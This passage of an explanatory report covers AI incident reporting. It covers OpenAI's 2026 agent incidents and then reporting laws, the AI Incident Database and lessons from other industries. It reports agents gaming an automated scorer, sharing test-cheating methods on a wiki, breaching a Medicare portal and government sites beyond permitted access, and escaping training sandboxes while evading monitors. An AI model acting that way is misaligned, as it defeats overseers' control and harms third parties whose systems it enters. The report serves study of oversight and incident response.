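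OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online as a main cause of the attack. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed the scorer would reject it because of how they had obtained it, so hiding the answers better would not remove the whole motive.

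OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the May warning and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. OpenAI also excluded its investigation process and planned repairs. The investigators could establish much about what the agents did, but not whether the company had responded well or whether its changes would work.

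Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, argued that groups such as METR depend for future access on the companies they investigate. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that the report notes every removal important to their conclusions.

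Wijk and colleagues acknowledge the pressure that Krueger describes. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" to analyse the transcripts, which were too long for three people to read in the time available.

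According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should examine, among other things, whether the misbehaviour came from particular training runs and whether the planned remedies would reliably address its causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. A quick first report could give other companies the basic facts, as long as the developer kept investigating.

### The delay in telling Australia

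The agent that entered the Medicare portal had been researching public spending on medical care. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company had begun a broad review of its models' activity after the Hugging Face attack, so one logged incident seems to have led the company to find others.

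Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The breach took place on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days later, 92 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and at least 29 more passed before it told the agency.

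OpenAI sent its email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw it the following afternoon during a daily check and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The email described a "security vulnerability", which could sound like a routine tip. A better opening would have said that OpenAI's agent had entered the agency's system on 19 June, and would have given a telephone number for someone who could explain the incident.

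OpenAI also had a chance to tell the Australian government about the breach in person when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, on 1 September. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, drawing on Guardian Australia, reports that the breach didn't come up. OpenAI's records would be needed to establish whether Altman knew about it then. If he didn't, staff had failed to tell him about a breach of a government system before he met one of that government's leaders.

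Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and acknowledged the company should have told those affected much sooner. Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* reports that he promised immediate incident reporting. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) adds that OpenAI had introduced monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model accesses the internet improperly.

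These promises address two separate delays. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew about the incident, while faster reporting could have saved the 29 days that followed. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It could publish how long it took to detect the activity in each case and how long it then took to notify the organisation, which would show whether Australia's experience was unusual.

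### The German wiki

OpenAI's silence about a German programming wiki is harder to explain as a failure to notice. Nolan describes findings by the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, that agents made more than 15,000 edits to the site over roughly two months and used its pages to share ways to cheat in tests. Moderators began deleting the pages in June, but the agents moved to others.

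The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. If so, the employees contained the incident, but without disclosure, the site's moderators wouldn't know who had damaged it and other developers wouldn't know to check for the same behaviour.

OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. It argued that the case resembled misbehaviour it had already disclosed and that the industry has no standard for deciding which incidents to report. It promised to publish a framework within weeks.

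This defence is partly right, because if a company announced every strange action by every agent, the important ones would be hard to notice. But thousands of edits to someone else's website are clearly important enough to announce. Nolan reports that the European Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when. OpenAI may therefore have told a regulator before it told the public.

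The case also weakens OpenAI's account of what it learned in July. In both cases, agents had used a message board to share ways of cheating. Yet the company presented the Hugging Face attack as a warning to the whole industry and didn't publicly mention the wiki until September. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress asked whether OpenAI knew of similar incidents. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

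### The second pause and the October restart

By 26 August, OpenAI had ended its two-week pause, but its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error during training and gained limited access to the internet. The incident may not have involved the same run, but it shows that the summer's changes had not secured every training environment.

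OpenAI did respond much faster. It appears to have stopped the affected run the same day, whereas 11 days passed in July between the first message on the main message board and the security alert. Better monitoring should produce faster responses like this, but one case can't establish how reliable the new monitoring is, especially when the only account is OpenAI's.

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a wider pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing several incidents from the summer. In one, agents found keys for accessing Department of Education data but collected only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without permission. Both agencies said they had found no serious effects. Transluce, which evaluates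 AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's website, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed this.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This condition didn't require a particular test score or outside approval, so the decision was entirely OpenAI's. A few days later, the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It resumed training on 1 October but didn't explain the restart publicly until it published *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October.

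Before restarting training, OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of the restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown flaws and escaped, after which it made repairs. OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is evidence that test isolation changed, but "trivially" doesn't rule out a harder route, and the agents had been persistent in July.

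The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found several other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier that year. One could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

A stronger condition for restarting would specify how many escape attempts must fail and require outsiders to run them. By the rule of three, even 300 failed attempts would leave open an escape rate of up to 1%, or up to 200 escapes among 20,000 agents. Lowering that limit to one escape would take 60,000 failed attempts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, so it can't rely on isolation alone and also needs monitors that stop any agents that escape.

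Australia's inquiries have so far produced more proposals than findings. In October, the parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review, including one on mandatory reporting. However, Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government didn't release the review's findings. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

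## Public incident records and legal duties to report

A developer's incident log is private unless the company publishes it or a law requires disclosure, but outsiders can keep their own records. If the nurse whose father took ibuprofen with warfarin told a newspaper, a volunteer could submit the article to the public AI Incident Database. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that he began building the database in late 2018 because companies kept repeating each other's mistakes, while aviation had become safer by studying its own. He writes that eight years later, companies and governments have not contributed records in the way he had hoped.

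### Who responds to a recorded incident

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed the database as it stood on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, mostly news articles. Since 2023, editors have tagged reports that contain a response, which the database defines as an official public statement from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. Only 48 incidents, or 5%, had a tagged response.

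Even that figure is too high. The researchers read the 163 tagged reports and found that only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. (One passage gives the total as 64, but 163 fits the paper's other figures.) Some of the others quoted a spokesperson whom a journalist or regulator had asked for comment, and these replies often blamed somebody else. For example, when a hospital's software for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, the developer said that customers could adjust the model to suit their practice. Other tagged reports described what victims, parents or politicians did rather than any response from a developer.

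The official statements contained little that another developer could use. Microsoft issued one after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages, another company did so after its security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre, and Google acknowledged that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical images. Richards and colleagues found that the companies promised to learn and improve, but didn't say what they had learned or what they would do differently.

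An incident was less likely to have a tagged response when one known organisation had both built and deployed the system. These incidents made up about 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses, or roughly 16 responses to 433 incidents (4%). When nobody knew who had built or deployed the system, the rate was about 15% (14 of 90). About 80% of those cases involved deepfakes, and the responses came from people who wanted something done about them.

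One of these cases shows how an incident can lead to change without any response from a developer. In 2023, girls at a high school in New Jersey learned that fake nude images of them were circulating among students. Parents organised meetings, the school promised to teach students about misuse of AI, and the police investigated. One of the girls and her mother lobbied politicians in Washington. New Jersey committed to drafting new laws, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. Richards and colleagues could trace who had pressed whom to act from the 21 tagged responses in the database entry.

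Companies seemed to respond more substantially when someone powerful was involved. In seven of the incidents that drew a response, the company that harmed users had both developed and deployed the system. Authorities held the company to account in three of these, including under existing trade and data laws, while most of the other responses were insubstantial. Detroit police announced new safeguards on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Microsoft published a blog post when Tay insulted users, but opened an official investigation within a month when another of its products harmed an organisation. The researchers call this evidence tentative, and it rests on very few cases.

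They found no responses in cases where a business had built its product on another company's language model. If the nurse's father had used a pharmacy's chatbot, for example, the pharmacy and the model's developer could each have left the explanation to the other.

### Why a missing response doesn't prove a missing fix

The 5% figure is not the share of incidents that led to a change. Developers might have fixed half of the 962 problems and announced only one fix in ten, or they might have fixed 5% and announced every one. Either way, the database would contain about 48 responses:

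962 × 0.50 × 0.10 ≈ 48

962 × 0.05 × 1.00 ≈ 48

A company may have good reason to repair a fault quietly, since announcing the repair confirms that the fault existed. Editors can also miss an announcement, because most of their sources are English-language news reports and a technical note on a company's website is recorded only if somebody submits it and an editor tags it. A response also doesn't prove that the company fixed the fault, as the vague official statements show.

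If a product is still available, outsiders could often test whether a recorded failure still occurs. They could take 50 chatbot failures from the database, try to reproduce each one on the current version enough times to catch an intermittent fault, and count how many remain. If a failure had gone, the test would not show whether the public record had contributed to the change.

### More incidents, or more people recording them

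The database has grown quickly since Richards and colleagues studied it. By the end of July 2026, its numbering had reached 1618, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new entries since the beginning of May. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that by October 2025 the year's total had already passed that of 2024.

These totals partly reflect how hard people looked for incidents. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo and worked backwards through the local news, so Kosovo now has a cluster of entries that other small countries lack. Some of the new entries concern events from several years ago. Atherton warns readers not to use such clusters to measure how often harm occurs.

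The method of collection affects the count even more. The OECD's monitor finds AI incidents and hazards by automatically processing news stories, and it had listed about 18,935 by November 2026, nearly 12 times as many as the hand-edited database. Yet incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news. Both collections depend on news coverage, so they'll miss most cases like the ibuprofen advice, which people wouldn't think to take to a reporter.

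### What the law requires

A reporting law can cover incidents that never made the news. The table compares five sets of rules. The descriptions of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 draw on Sidhu and colleagues, and those of the EU code and the Chinese rules draw on the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Must the company correct the problem? |
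|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National regulators | Yes, the provider must investigate and take corrective action |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | A serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, updates every 4 weeks, final report within 60 days of resolution | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | The report must give the root cause and any corrective action |
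| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report | No, notification only |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | No, notification only |
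| China, 2023 rules on generative AI | Unlawful content, or misuse by a user | "Promptly" | The relevant authorities | Yes, the provider must remove the content and, where necessary, retrain or adjust the model |

The governor's office announced New York's deadline and recipient when she signed the act in December 2025. The act's original trigger was at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Legislators later replaced it with California's definition.

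Not all of these duties apply yet. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Article 73 covers systems the EU classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medicine. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties on such systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 will probably have little effect before then.

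The EU code is voluntary, and companies sign it to show that they comply with the separate part of the Act that covers general-purpose models. Signatories must look for incidents in news reports, research papers and databases, so they couldn't ignore the nurse's newspaper article just because she never filled in the company's form. They must also give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents, and keep the records for at least five years.

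California's definition is much narrower than it sounds. An event counts as a critical safety incident in four situations:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage.
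3. The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count in a test designed to provoke the deception.

If the nurse's father had died of a bleed after following the chatbot's advice, the developer would not have had to report it to California, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it and one death does not count as a catastrophe under the law. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have to be reported either, for similar reasons. Under the EU code, by contrast, a death could count as a serious incident even if a model contributed to it only indirectly.

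The Hugging Face breach is a harder case. Nobody was injured, so only the fourth clause could apply, and lawyers could argue at length about whether the agents' behaviour showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. OpenAI would be the first to decide whether the incident had to be reported, because the authorities can't review that decision until they know about the incident.

The European definition covers many more kinds of harm but leaves out near misses. A regulator would therefore hear about a patient who bled to death after following advice, but not about 500 others who got the same advice and happened not to follow it.

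### What companies had promised, and what they have filed

Companies could have set up their own reporting arrangements before most of these duties began. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for each developer's framework for reporting serious incidents and found no information about one at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Several companies state in published frameworks that they accept complaints, but that is different from having a framework for reporting serious incidents.

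Anthropic had said it would notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the company's second safety level required, and Google DeepMind had said it aimed to share information about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk to the public. Both promises depended on what a model could do, so neither would have covered an incident with a less dangerous model. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy that contained its promise.

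Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers national security and public safety. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the companies were using the agreement.

The Chinese developer Z.ai gave the most specific answers in the institute's survey. It said that it could roll every copy of a deployed model back to an earlier version within 12 hours, that it had tested this within the past year, and that it had a 24-hour channel to government agencies. These are the company's own claims, but a regulator could check them by asking for a demonstration.

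Very little is public about the reports that companies have since filed under the new rules. For example, the date of OpenAI's report to the European Commission about the German wiki isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether the company met a deadline. McGregor wrote in June 2026 that the infrastructure for collecting and analysing such reports on a large scale didn't exist yet.

A regulator could publish useful figures without naming any company. For each year, it could state how many reports it received, how long after discovery they arrived, how many faults developers had corrected, and how many of those corrections someone had tested. The number of reports alone would be as hard to interpret as a count of user complaints.

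### Design choices from nine older industries

Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They found that a system usually either helps people learn from failures or holds somebody responsible for them. Few do both, because people are less likely to describe their mistakes to an agency that can fine them.

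Since 1975, pilots and other aviation staff have been able to send voluntary, confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. Serious accidents go through a separate, compulsory process.

An organisation that receives a confidential report knows who sent it and can ask follow-up questions, such as which version of the model the person was using, which it can't do if the report is anonymous. Anonymity still makes sense for employees who fear for their jobs, although Wei and Heim note that some people stay afraid even when they can report anonymously. Companies that must report by law usually have to give their names.

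A mandatory system needs a precise definition of what to report, because companies will use any gaps to avoid reporting. American carmakers once avoided giving regulators documents about safety defects by denying that the problems were defects or were related to safety. One of them later recalled cars for a problem it had denied was a safety defect. Companies could make the same kind of argument about SB 53's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk".

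Mandatory reporting also misses problems the company doesn't know about. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. People with a complaint about a chatbot will probably also go to the company first, so a regulator that relies on the public will hear few of these complaints. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report a short list of severe events and letting anyone report lesser ones voluntarily. The mandatory list could grow once the agency had learned to handle the volume.

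Reports then have to reach someone who can use them. The US Coast Guard runs a single national centre that takes reports of anything from chemical spills to railway accidents and passes each to the right agency. In US cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. Once New York's law takes effect in January 2027, an AI developer with an incident that affects Europe, California and New York could face three sets of deadlines. A single standard form would at least let it write one account instead of three.

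### Evidence that reporting improves safety

Hospitals have collected incident reports for decades, and the reports reveal problems. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. Under a rule that covered only serious harm, a regulator would not have seen more than 99% of them. In an emergency department, staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, families and hospital risk managers also identified some.

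These studies measure what reports detect, not how many reports changed how a ward works. Hospital staff have complained of having plenty of data but little improvement. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary reporting in American health care missed many incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare.

Drug safety offers clearer examples of incidents that changed the rules. More than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had sold without safety tests. Congress responded with a 1938 law that required evidence of safety before a drug went on sale, and in 1962 it required manufacturers to report adverse reactions. According to Gailmard and colleagues, these reports have helped regulators identify and recall unsafe products. The legal duty seems to have mattered, because manufacturers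 required to report send about 90% of the reports in the central database of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But calculating how often reports lead to action would also require counting those that led to none.

Aviation's confidential system had received more than two million reports by 2023. It regularly warns the industry about hazards and has provided information that no other source had. Its coverage of some types of event can be very high. One study estimated that people report 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Reporting alone does not explain the fall in accidents, however, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades.

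The best evidence on outcomes comes from data breaches. When American states required companies to report breaches to the state attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, according to a 2023 study by Kesari that Wei and Heim describe. Some states had exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Breach complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Complaints probably fell because companies took more care once they knew they would have to report breaches, which is a different benefit from learning how a breach happened.

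Warnings can also lead to measurable repairs. In a pilot that began in 2022, the US cybersecurity agency CISA told more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems, and Gailmard and colleagues report that this led to the repair of more than three million flaws. CISA already knew what was wrong and whom to tell, but often neither is known when an incident is first reported.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

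A patch usually removes a software weakness. A language model that gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations might still do so in 0.5% after a repair, and the rate could rise again with the next version. An AI regulator would therefore need failure rates and the number of tests used to measure them, whereas CISA can often count closed cases.

Aviation also has investigators. After an autonomous test vehicle killed a pedestrian, official inquiries published enough detail for Macrae to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. Richards and colleagues point out that most incidents in the AI Incident Database have had no such inquiry. Dixon and Frase propose an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. It could examine a developer's records without an invitation, whereas the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face breach did so on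 terms that OpenAI set.

The reporters also differ, since pilots, mechanics and controllers share professional training and can recognise a hazard, while the man on warfarin could not. Labour unions help run some of aviation's voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. Competition is another obstacle, because developers that won't disclose their training data are unlikely to explain to rivals why a model failed.

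Even industries that resemble aviation have struggled to copy its incident reporting. The US railway regulator set up a confidential system for reporting near misses and asked NASA to run it. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Evidently, companies need to see that their reports lead to something, as well as being promised confidentiality. An AI reporting system could show this by publishing each hazard it had identified and what developers had done about it.

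### Liability and candid records

McGregor thinks fear of lawsuits is the main reason companies don't share their incidents. Someone suing over a defective product has to show harm, and a good incident record describes the harm and its causes. Courts can order a company to hand such records to the other side, so the companies that understand a failure best have a strong reason not to write it down. The risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases waiting.

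In other fields, companies and individuals often give legal uncertainty as a reason for not reporting incidents, and some firms keep fewer records of security incidents in case a court asks for them. In a survey of health care providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the law protected their reports from disclosure in lawsuits.

McGregor recommends that a company's own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements, worded so that they don't add to its liability. That may be the most a cautious company will accept, but an engineer told only to "test medical advice in long conversations" can't reproduce the failure without the original conversation. The company could also lose the dated link between the nurse's complaint and the change, which is the best evidence that one led to the other.

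Legal protection for reports is more promising, but it matters who gets it. Of the 11 reporting systems that Gailmard and colleagues compare, four clearly give people who report protection from civil liability. In two of these, both run by the FDA, the protection covers health care providers who report voluntarily, but not manufacturers who must report. The equivalent for AI would protect the nurse, or an employee who noticed the fault, and leave the developer responsible for its product. The vaccine system also protects manufacturers.

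Data-breach laws show that legal protection for companies that report incidents isn't always necessary. California requires companies to report breaches and publishes the reports without offering such protection, yet companies comply often enough for the records to be useful. But breach notices mostly state facts, such as what the thieves took and when, and don't include an engineer's opinion that the company should have acted sooner.

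A law could require separate filings for these two kinds of information. After a serious incident, the developer would file an unprotected notice with the date, the model version, the harm and what it had changed. It would send its analysis of the causes to a separate safety body, and nobody could use that analysis in court. In the warfarin case, the developer would report in the notice that the model recommended ibuprofen and that a patient bled. In the protected analysis, it might add that staff had seen two similar complaints in March and marked them as minor.

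The father's lawyer would want that last detail, so protecting it disadvantages people who have been harmed. To limit this disadvantage, the protection should cover only the analysis written for the safety body. The conversation, the original complaints and the log entries from March would remain available to a court, and a company couldn't hide them by attaching copies to its report. A company should also lose the protection if its report leaves out facts it knew.

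This wouldn't stop a company from recording very little. The law would also have to specify which records a developer must keep and for how long, as the EU code does with its five-year minimum. The penalty for destroying them would have to be larger than what the company could hope to save in court.
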